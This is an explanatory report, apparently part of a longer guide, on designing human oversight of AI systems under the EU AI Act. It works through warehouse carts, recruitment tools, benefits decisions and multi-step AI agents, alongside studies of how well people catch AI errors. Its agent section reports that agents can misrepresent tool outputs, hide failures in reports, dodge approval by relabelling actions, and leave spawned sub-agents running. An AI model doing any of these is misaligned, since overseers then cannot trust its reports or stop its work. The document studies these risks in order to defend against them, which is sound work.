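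None of the three headings covers approval of every output. The closest is a heading in the part on remote biometric identification, which refers to "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". This matches the AI Act, which requires prior approval only for those systems. A provider can still choose approval for other systems, but it is apparently not a fourth general category.

A product can combine the categories. The cart might send an alert when its route is blocked and also record every stop for a weekly review. The review could reveal that half the stops happen at the same corner.

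### The four intervention functions

A person who notices a problem also needs a way to act on it. Clause 5.7 of the draft has separate headings for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. Article 14 of the AI Act uses the same ideas without defining them, so the explanations here follow their ordinary meaning.

| Function | What the person does | What the product needs |
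|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Leaves an output unused | An output that doesn't take effect by itself, and a way to do the task without it |
| Override | Puts their own decision in place of the system's | A command that takes priority, and protection against the system changing it back |
| Reverse | Undoes an output that has already taken effect | A record of the earlier state, a known deadline and a way to correct every system that received the output |
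| Move to a safe state | Interrupts operation without creating a new danger | A defined safe state for each situation, and a stop command that works even if the AI doesn't |

A recruiter can disregard a ranking only if the software also shows applications in another order, such as by date. If the only list is sorted by score, a recruiter who wants to ignore the score has to open all 200 files.

A human override can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a recruiter may move an applicant from place 140 to place 8, and overnight the tool recalculates the list and moves the applicant back. To prevent this, the software has to store the human decision separately and keep it until a person changes it. It should also make clear whether a person or the system is in control. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), a draft technical specification, warns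 that a transfer of control can create uncertainty on both sides. A supervisor may believe an automated cart is waiting for instructions when it has resumed its route.

An output becomes harder to reverse as it spreads. If a benefits office wrongly records a claimant as having moved abroad, correcting its own database isn't enough once the housing office and the health insurer have copied the entry. The provider needs to know where outputs go and should ideally delay passing them on until the period for easy correction has ended.

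The command that puts the system in a safe state shouldn't run through the component that may have failed, because a frozen program can't carry out a command to shut itself down. The person also needs confirmation that the system has stopped, because a cart that has lost its connection may look stationary on the screen while it is still moving.

The functions have to match the category of measure. A provider shouldn't supply only a stop button for weekly review of completed decisions, because the button can't reverse them.

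### Why a remote supervisor can't protect a person in the aisle

At 2 metres per second on a dry floor, the cart takes 1.33 metres to stop. If a person appears 3 metres ahead, braking has to begin within the first 1.67 metres, which the cart covers in about 0.8 seconds.

Research on automated cars shows roughly how long people take to resume control. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues combined 129 studies and found average times of about 2.7 seconds. In a simulator study without time pressure, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading were slower and varied more than those who had been monitoring the car.

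Pressing a stop button is simpler than taking over a steering wheel, so these figures may be somewhat pessimistic for the warehouse. But network delay also reduces the time a remote supervisor has to react. If the video takes 0.25 seconds to reach the screen and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, only about half a second remains to notice the person, understand the danger and press the button. Someone waiting for this event with a finger on the button might occasionally manage it, but nobody can do so reliably through an eight-hour shift.

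With the same network delay, the cart needs 7.4 metres to stop if the response takes 2.7 seconds, and more than 53 metres if it takes 25.7 seconds. If the cart slows to 0.5 metres per second, it needs 1.6 metres with the faster response, which fits within the 3 metres available, but still about 13 metres with the slower one. Average response times are also a poor basis for protection, because many responses take longer.

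A cart that can detect the person can brake by itself, so an alert doesn't solve the problem. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on the automatic stop rather than the supervisor to control this hazard.

The supervisor is much more useful once the cart has stopped. When a fallen pallet blocks the route, the cart stops and sends an alert with a camera image. The supervisor can ask someone to move the pallet, check that the aisle is clear and restart the cart. If this takes ten minutes, the warehouse loses time but nobody gets hurt. A cart blocking a fire exit is an exception, so its alert should go to the top of the list.

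A supervisor is also suited to handling repeated faults, because the person can judge several events together and has time to do so. A scanner that resets once may need no attention, but three resets in an hour suggest that it is about to fail. The cart can stop after each reset and, after the third, call the supervisor, who takes the cart out of service.

Other industries give human operators much more time than the cart could. Under UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, a driver generally has at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. German nuclear safety rules require automatic systems to control design-basis accidents without manual action for the first 30 minutes. These are design allowances, not measured response times, but they show how cautious engineers can be about relying even on trained people.

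### A rejected applicant leaves days to intervene

Speed is hardly a problem for the CV-ranking tool. If the tool ranks an applicant too low ten days before interviews, the recruiter has that long to put the applicant back on the list. The recruiter can even withdraw a rejection letter in that time, although the applicant may have accepted another job.

The difficulty is finding the mistake. In the earlier example, the tool wrongly excludes 200 of 40,000 applicants a year, or one in 200. A recruiter who rereads 20 randomly chosen low-ranked applications a week would find about one wrongly excluded applicant every ten weeks. If all 200 are among the 4,000 applicants over 55, rereading 20 applications a week from that group would find about one a week. Statistics that compare age groups can therefore help the recruiter find about ten times as many mistakes in the same time.

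This assumes that the recruiter recognises the error on seeing the file. With two similar applicants for one place, there may be no obviously right order. Applicants can help because they know their own experience, which the tool may have misread. An employer that gives reasons for a rejection and accepts objections until the interviews has another way to detect errors, though applicants who doubt that objecting will help may not do so.

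The reaction timeframe ends when the employer fills the last interview place, not when it sends the letters. The provider can lengthen the timeframe by having the tool hold back a few places or delay rejections, and can also show the recruiter how long a decision can still be reversed. Without such a deadline, the recruiter might review a decision after the job has gone to someone else, and the review could still look complete in the records.

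### Approval as the default in the Spanish guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, takes a stricter view of decisions about people. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when they produce many outputs. It advises against relying on intervention after the fact because effects on fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA plans to update it as the standards develop.

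AESIA applies this to two hypothetical products. A public official validates each amount that an aid-granting system proposes for a family. For an insulin pump, a doctor validates or adjusts the next dose before the patient refills the pump and administers the insulin. In both cases, the system records its proposal and the person's final decision, so an auditor can see how often the two differ.

The approach is convincing where the harm is serious, a person can recognise a wrong output and the caseload leaves enough time. It fits the aid system reasonably well. The insulin example works only because treatment pauses for the doctor, whereas the pump described earlier adjusts the dose overnight without such a pause.

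The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Its definition of oversight requires at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This person doesn't necessarily have to approve every output. Baum and Laux argue that well-designed supervision of a running system may protect people better than an approval step in which someone rubber-stamps outputs.

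AESIA's guide uses "human-on-the-loop" for intervention after an action, whereas the term usually includes live supervision by someone who can stop the system. A provider that follows the guide might therefore overlook alert-triggered intervention, which lies between approving every action and reviewing every action later.

The guide also leaves the choice of autonomy level to the deployer, while the provider supplies the technical means. Under Article 14(3), however, the provider must identify the oversight measures before sale. The guide and the Article are compatible if the provider defines which levels are acceptable and the deployer chooses among them. A hospital, for example, may then add an approval step but can't remove one that the provider's risk assessment depends on.

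AESIA requires a way to deactivate the system immediately at every level of oversight, in addition to any business continuity plan. For systems such as the water network, Article 14's requirement of a halt "in a safe state" is a better test than immediate deactivation.

International guidance is less prescriptive so far. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, covers human control and monitoring for all types of organisation. According to ETUC, the final ballot was due to end in February 2026, but Portail Qualité still listed the document as under development in July. Because it is guidance, it would not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

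The draft extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability published in April 2024. Under the 2023 draft of that specification, designers should estimate the cost of a handover and keep its time and complexity within reasonable limits. The 2023 draft also provides for testing whether control works. However, its "controller" can be a person or another external agent, so a system that satisfies it may have no human overseer.

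### A table for choosing the measure

The examples suggest four questions for each risk scenario: how much time there is, whether someone can undo the harm, whether a person can recognise the problem and how many cases there are.

| Scenario | Time available | Reversible? | Can a person recognise it? | Number of cases | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps in front of the cart | 0.8 seconds | No | Yes, but too late | Many encounters per shift | Automatic stop, with later review of near misses |
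| Pallet blocks the cart's route | Minutes | Yes | Yes, on camera | A few an hour | Alert to a supervisor |
| Water network behaves oddly after an update | Minutes to hours | Partly | An experienced engineer may notice before the alarms do | One update at a time | Continuous monitoring for a limited period |
| Tool ranks an applicant too low | Days | Until the interview places are full | Rarely from one file, more easily from group figures | 40,000 a year | Review before the interviews, with power to reverse |
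| Tool proposes to refuse rent support | Days, if the letter waits | Partly, but the family may miss a rent payment | Yes, with the full file | A limited share of claims | Approval before the decision takes effect |

Time comes first because a lack of it can rule out human intervention. If a person realistically needs more time to respond than is available, live oversight is the wrong measure, however well trained the person is. If there is enough time, the next question is whether a person would recognise the problem. If not, the provider has to supply better information or look for patterns across cases before it considers an approval button.

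Whether the person must act before the output takes effect then depends on how reversible its effects are. Acting beforehand is only realistic if the number of cases is manageable. An official who spends six minutes on each claim can consider 80 claims in an eight-hour day without breaks. A system that proposes 800 refusals a day would need at least ten officials, or the provider would have to narrow the cases that require approval.

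Human oversight can't adequately address some combinations of risk factors. If a system handles thousands of cases and could cause irreversible harm that people can't recognise, human approval only gives the appearance of protection. The provider then has to change the design or narrow the intended purpose. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, the provider shouldn't sell the system for that use.

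The provider still needs to estimate severity when using the table. A few minutes to respond may be plenty for a blocked cart but too little for a chemical leak, where a supervisor's failure to answer could kill someone. For severe harm, the provider needs a margin between the expected response time and the deadline, and an automatic measure in case nobody responds.

### A software agent with hundreds of steps

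An AI agent makes the choice harder because one task contains many different scenarios. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the earlier combined draft on logging, transparency and human oversight was meant to cover all types of AI system, including autonomous multi-step systems. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems intended to work largely without people. The four questions are still useful if the provider applies them to the agent's actions rather than the agent as a whole.

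An AI agent might move a company's customer records to a new database in 600 steps over three hours, or one step every 18 seconds. An employee who needs a minute to judge each step would take ten hours to approve them all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the likely result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

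The provider could divide the steps by their effects:

| Type of step | Number | Effect of a mistake | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading records and running tests | 480 | Usually none outside the test area | Log for later review |
| Changing a working copy | 116 | The company can restore the copy | Alerts and checks at fixed points |
| Emailing customers, switching databases, deleting the old records and cancelling the old contract | 4 | Difficult or impossible to undo | Approval before each step |

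Four approvals of ten minutes each take 40 minutes, and the employee can compare the data before deciding. But the saving depends on sorting the steps correctly. For example, the agent may email private records that it read in an earlier, seemingly harmless step. The provider should therefore attach the approval requirement to the tools that send emails or delete data, so the agent can't avoid it by describing the action differently.

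Checks at fixed points deal with mistakes that build up. Suppose the agent confuses days and months in step 12, then treats those dates as correct for the rest of the task. Each later step may look sensible by itself. If the switch to the new database is step 590, nearly three hours pass between the first sign and the last good moment to intervene. That is enough time to catch the error, but only if someone compares converted records with the originals. Checking a sample of 50 records after the first hour would probably reveal it.

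Reviewing the final report protects less well because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents can misrepresent their tools' outputs or write reports that conceal failures. They also describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. The approval screen should therefore show the actual command, the number of records affected and a comparison produced by separate software, along with the agent's explanation.

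The stop function also has to cover the whole task. If the agent has started three other agents, stopping the first may leave the others running. To prevent this, the provider can give all the agents temporary access rights that one command withdraws. If the agent has already emailed 5,000 customers, the employee can stop further emails but can't recall the ones it sent.

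## How much risk a human overseer removes

A manufacturer that counts human oversight as a protective measure has to estimate how often the overseer will prevent the harm. For the warehouse cart, a supervisor would have to catch nine in ten dangerous failures to make up for lowering the required performance level from e to d. In recent experiments, people checking AI output caught far fewer errors than that, especially when it looked plausible and nothing drew attention to the mistake.

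### Four steps that all have to succeed

An overseer has to notice the problem, understand it, decide on the right response and act in time. If one step fails, the later ones don't help, so:

chance of preventing the harm = notice × understand × decide × act in time

Each term is the chance that the step succeeds if the earlier ones did. Suppose the water network's software slowly raises the pressure too far. The engineer has a 90 per cent chance of noticing, an 85 per cent chance of realising that the software is at fault rather than a sensor, a 95 per cent chance of deciding to stop it and a 90 per cent chance of doing so before a pipe bursts. Multiplying these gives a 65 per cent chance that the engineer stops the software in time.

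| Success rate of each step | Harm prevented | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 66% | 2.9 |
| 95% | 81% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 96% | 25 |

To prevent nine in ten harmful events, each step has to succeed more than 97 per cent of the time.

Splitting up the task also helps the provider decide what to improve. A clearer alarm that raises the engineer's chance of understanding the problem to 99 per cent brings the total to 76 per cent, while a faster stop function that raises the chance of completing the last step to 99 per cent brings it only to 72 per cent. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, divides tasks similarly in its method for analysing human actions but adds coordination between teams, which matters if the engineer has to phone someone else to close a valve.

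### The tenfold limit in process safety

The same question arises at chemical plants that rely on an operator to respond to an alarm. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. A failure rate of one in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with regular monitoring.

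Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years if nobody responded to its alarm. An operator who fails one time in ten reduces that to once in 100 years. Under HSE's guidance for its inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant that claims more than a tenfold reduction has to treat the sensor, alarm and operator together as a safety instrumented system. The usual engineering standard for such systems then applies to the operator as well as the equipment.

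Even the tenfold credit comes with conditions. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, a paper by two process-safety consultants, list the following:

- The operator can detect the deviation, diagnose it, decide and act before the harm occurs.
- The response is physically possible. Some valves take several people more than an hour to close.
- A written guide covers the response, and operators have trained for it.
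- If the plant relies on drills as its evidence, each operator practises about once a year, and the plant records the results.
- The operator is independent of whatever caused the problem.

Under the best conditions, Bridges and Clark expect a failure rate of about 5 per cent, which analysts normally round up to 10 per cent. They estimate that fatigue can multiply human error by up to 20, enough to turn a 5 per cent failure rate into almost certain failure, and that a badly managed workload can multiply it by up to 10.

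AI oversight often fails the independence condition. Bridges and Clark don't count a check by anyone in the workgroup that made the original mistake, including its supervisor, because colleagues come to trust each other. HSE (2016) rejects credit for an operator who relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or who has other demands on their time. By these rules, a cart manufacturer would get no credit for a supervisor who sees only alerts from the vision model, since that model may have missed the person. An employer also couldn't count a recruiter as a check on ranking criteria that the recruiter wrote.

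No AI standard appears to set a comparable limit. The AI Act contains no figure, and DIN's contents list doesn't show whether the draft human oversight standard does. Until a standard sets a limit, a provider could adopt the factor of ten as its own. Even that would be generous for many AI systems, because a plant operator responds to a clear alarm with a rehearsed procedure, whereas a recruiter has to find the error first.

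### Estimating the error rate for a particular task

Human reliability analysis replaces the flat one-in-ten assumption with an estimate for the task. SPAR-H, a widely used American method, divides the task into diagnosis and action, as *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* explains. *SPAR-H*, an unofficial online reference, gives basic error rates of 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. The analyst multiplies these rates by factors for conditions such as available time, stress, complexity and experience. Boring and Blackman count eight such factors, some of which can also lower the rate. Under the NRC's official guidance, the analyst then adjusts for dependence, since someone who has just made one error may be more likely to make another.

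Suppose the engineer has little time and the situation is complex. If, for illustration, the time pressure multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by ten and the complexity doubles it, that chance rises from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, while pressing the wrong button remains a minor concern.

HSE recommends combining such calculations with a description of how people do the task, and warns that the calculations require expertise and are open to user error. The basic rate for action comes from tasks such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and there is no established rate for recognising an unfair ranking. A provider of recruitment software therefore needs to measure how overseers perform with its own product.

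### Professionals overseeing discriminatory recommendations

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on overseers, in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public do sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, and trained AI models on the results. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these people, chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, and earned more if the person they chose did well.

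The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 had no AI, a second group of 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third group of 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. They followed neither very often: even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This small influence still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

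Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI than they did by using their own judgement, yet the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. People may override the wrong recommendations, so a high override rate is poor evidence of good oversight.

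The experiment rewarded participants for choosing applicants who performed well, not for treating them fairly, and showed only six characteristics of each applicant. A recruiter with full files and a clear duty to look for discrimination might do better. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

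### When a person makes the AI's decisions worse

The usual baseline for such studies is a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

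Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the better of the two, but when the person was better, the combination outperformed both. Wilson and colleagues suggest that improving a model may therefore lead to poorer outcomes, but decisions can improve even when the person becomes a hindrance. For example, a better model might raise the AI's accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent and the combination's from 87 to 91.

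Average accuracy also treats all errors alike, whereas an overseer may be worth having to catch a few severe ones. How the human and the AI are combined matters too. In the MASAI trial, for example, radiologists supported by AI found more cancers than radiologists without it.

Wrong advice can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so even they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

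### People approving the actions of AI agents

Studies of AI agents come closest to testing approval as a safeguard, because the researchers know which actions were wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions.

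Some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome. In this group, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call, the blocking rate would have been 68 per cent.

Another 35 participants first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask", which sent the decision back to them, for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Participants in all groups felt they had a high degree of control.

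Errors are harder to catch when they are hidden in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each and had an AI agent write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Of the 71 hidden defects for which an outcome was recorded, they resolved 28 (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

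The lowest detection rate comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code asks users to approve commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, which alone is weak evidence of poor review, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of the commands were safe. In a test with dangerous commands, described by the software site Hyrax, people caught only 143 of 1,053. Their detection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89 per cent. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it used the comparison to justify switching most of its users to automated review.

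| Test | Errors that people caught | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Yan: approval of every action | 59.6% | 2.5 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: hidden defects in code | 39% | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's test, as reported by Hyrax: dangerous commands | 13.6% | 1.2 |

The last column assumes that every caught error would otherwise have caused harm and that all errors are equally serious. None of the results comes near a factor of ten. They also shouldn't serve as general error rates for overseers, because the tasks differed and the researchers chose which errors to include.

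Poor prompts explain part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, for instance by switching off the prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command but not its effect on the files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

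Sending people fewer cases can therefore make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that safety is highest when only some actions are referred. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If software refers the 50 most suspicious, including eight dangerous ones, and an attentive reviewer catches 80 per cent of the dangerous actions referred, the reviewer stops about six. A tired reviewer who has to approve all 1,000 and catches 14 per cent of the dangerous ones stops one or two. The benefit disappears if the software can't tell which actions are suspicious. People may also disagree about this, since reviewers in the same study agreed only moderately when they labelled 125 actions for risk.

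### When overseers do better

Dissanayake and colleagues offer the clearest evidence on what helps overseers find faults. Participants readily recognised faulty code when a visible check failed. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came directly after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a warning makes people more attentive only briefly.

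Skill also mattered, with advanced programmers resolving 57 per cent of hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. After they saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the study had no group without feedback.

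People can also correct a system when they have information it lacks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. But in an experiment described in the same article, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it.

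Better displays don't necessarily make overseers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies, including a test of an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

### Loss of skill

An overseer who is good at the job in the first month may be worse at it after two years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the task they must take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents add to the problem because people who learn a task with an agent may never gain the skills needed to check the agent's work.

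Evidence from medicine supports the concern. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the decline.

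A risk assessment therefore cannot rely indefinitely on a detection rate measured before sale. If detection depends on the overseer's skill, the provider should estimate the rate again after people have used the system for some time, or specify that overseers regularly practise without it.

### The case against oversight rules, and the reply

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people can't provide the oversight such rules require. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's warning that the rules create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. An agency might decline to buy a benefits tool that wrongly refuses one family in 20, but buy it if an official has to sign each refusal. If the official catches few of the errors, the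 agency has accepted the tool because of a rule that didn't make it much safer. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit their justification to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and its maker. The official who signed 400 benefit decisions in a day could be blamed in this way, even though someone else set the caseload and designed the screen.

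Defenders of oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a human in the loop doesn't solve every problem but notes that oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. *Better together* cites two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, on airline passenger data and on SCHUFA, that link human intervention to fairness. A person who loses a benefit can explain their situation to an official and ask for reasons, which may matter to them even if the decision stays the same. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous lending decisions, where the data don't capture an applicant's circumstances.

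The two sides partly answer different questions. Dignity and accountability are good reasons for the law to require human oversight, but they don't reduce the number of wrongful refusals, so a provider can't list them in a risk file as protection against error. The provider should count human review as reducing risk only to the extent that tests show officials catch errors, and should reduce the remaining risk by other means. This would also answer much of Green's objection, because an official's signature would no longer make a flawed tool look safe. To answer Elish's objection, the provider should also record what the official saw, how long they had and whether they could still change the outcome, so that an investigator can tell whether the official was careless or couldn't have prevented the error.

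### Testing for automation bias before sale

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone achieves little. The Joint Research Centre warned its participants about the discriminatory AI, and the programmers knew that the visible checks were incomplete. The draft human oversight standard has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias (5.5.1) and testing for it (5.5.2). Their headings don't show which test or pass mark the draft requires, but the experiments suggest that a practical method is to insert known errors and count how many of them overseers catch.

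For the program that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans, a test could work like this:

1. Before the test, the provider sets the detection rate that its risk assessment depends on.
2. It recruits doctors with the experience stated in the instructions, including junior doctors on night shifts if they will use the program.
3. It collects archived scans with a confirmed diagnosis and inserts wrong results that resemble the program's real mistakes. Some should be obvious and others convincing.
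4. The doctors work through the scans at a realistic pace, without knowing which results are wrong. A comparison group reads the same scans without the program.
5. The provider counts the errors that doctors catch, the correct results they wrongly override and any change over the shift.

The comparison group makes it possible to separate errors caused by automation bias from errors caused by difficult scans. Suppose doctors without the program diagnose 80 per cent of the test scans correctly, but doctors who see a wrong result from it diagnose only 50 per cent correctly. Of the second group's 50 per cent error rate, 30 percentage points are due to the program's influence and 20 to the difficulty of the scans. A clearer warning might reduce the errors due to the program but would do little about the others.

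Needless overrides matter because a doctor who rejected every result would catch all the errors but make the program useless. Confidence ratings are a poor substitute for counting, as the programmers' misplaced confidence shows. Dissanayake and colleagues also tried eye movements and heart measurements, but neither reliably showed whether someone had found a defect.

The detection rate a provider can claim depends on how many errors the test includes. To support a rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, doctors have to catch all of 29 inserted errors, or at least 45 of 46. This assumes that the results are independent, so the provider should spread the errors over many doctors, because a test in which one doctor sees all 29 mainly measures that doctor's performance.

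The program's errors should also be about as rare in the test as in practice, because people who find a mistake in every third scan will stay alert. If the program is wrong once in 200 scans, 29 doctors could each read 200 scans, including one that the program got wrong. That takes 5,800 readings, which is expensive. A cheaper test with more frequent errors is still useful for comparing two screen designs, but it will probably overstate how many errors doctors catch in everyday work.

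If the test fails, the provider can change the display, give doctors more time or have them record their own diagnosis before seeing the program's result, and then retest with new scans. If detection remains too low, ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommends not relying on human oversight at all. Under the AI Act, the provider would still have to supply the oversight functions, but it shouldn't count them as protection in its risk assessment.

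## Who carries out the measures and who checks the choice

A test before sale shows how many wrong outputs overseers catch under test conditions. If overseers had six minutes per case in the test and a customer's staff have two, the result is a poor guide to how many the staff will catch. Protection therefore depends on the provider, the deployer and whoever checks their work.

### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

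Under Article 14(3) of the AI Act, the provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The division mostly depends on what each of them controls. The provider of a benefits tool can program it to hold back every refusal letter until an official confirms the decision, but it can't give the official time to read the file.

In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, a measure left to the deployer also has to be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", so a provider shouldn't assign work that its customers can't do. For example, a town hall with 30 employees could check a sample of decisions every month, but it probably lacks both the data and the statisticians to test the model for bias.

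A deployer that changes the built-in measures can become the provider itself. Under Article 25, this happens if the change is a substantial modification, such as one that the original provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance. If a city's IT department removed the confirmation step, that would probably count as a substantial modification. An employer can also become a provider by using a general chatbot, which isn't classed as high-risk, to rank job applicants. The employer then has to choose the oversight measures itself.

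### From the risk file to the benefits office

Suppose a company sells a tool that proposes decisions on rent support, and a city's benefits office buys it. The tool proposes 100 refusals a day. The company has improved the model as far as it can, but ten of those refusals are still wrong, so it requires an official to approve each refusal. In its tests, officials catch seven of the ten if they have the full file and six minutes per case. The company judges the remaining three acceptable because families can appeal.

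Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, including the technical aids that help people interpret outputs. The instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Useful instructions would state the conditions under which the test succeeded, because the risk file depends on them: six minutes for the review, access to the full file, and officials with a certain level of experience. An instruction such as "Qualified staff should review refusals" would not specify them.

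Under Article 26(2), the city must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Reviewing 100 refusals takes ten hours, so the city needs at least two officials, plus trained substitutes for holidays and illness. Authority means that the officials can grant support even when the tool proposes refusing it. If they have to justify disagreeing with the tool in writing, but not agreeing with it, they have a good reason not to use their formal authority.

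The Digital Omnibus rewrote the AI Act's general rule on AI literacy. According to the text on EUR-Lex, providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The stricter rule for overseers in Article 26(2) remains, so a one-hour online course for the whole office may satisfy the general rule without preparing the two reviewers.

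The city must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national authority that checks products on sale). If one of the two reviewers leaves, the other has less than five minutes per case, so the city is no longer following the instructions. It must then find another reviewer or put fewer claims through the tool. The city also needs a manual procedure, because families still need their rent paid while the tool is off.

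Article 27 also requires the city, as a public body, to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who the tool could harm and in what ways, how the city will implement human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The city notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, but the Act doesn't make it wait for approval. It updates the assessment when circumstances change.

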